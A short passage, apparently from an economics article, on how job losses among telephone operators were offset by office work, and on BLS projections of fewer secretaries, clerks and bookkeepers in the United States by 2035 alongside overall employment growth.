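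The young women who could no longer become operators benefited from a long expansion of office work. People who would once have started in a call centre are less likely to have that alternative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the United States to have 6% fewer secretaries and general office clerks by 2035, and almost 6% fewer bookkeeping clerks. It still expects total employment to grow by 5.9 million, so most of their openings will have to come from other kinds of work.
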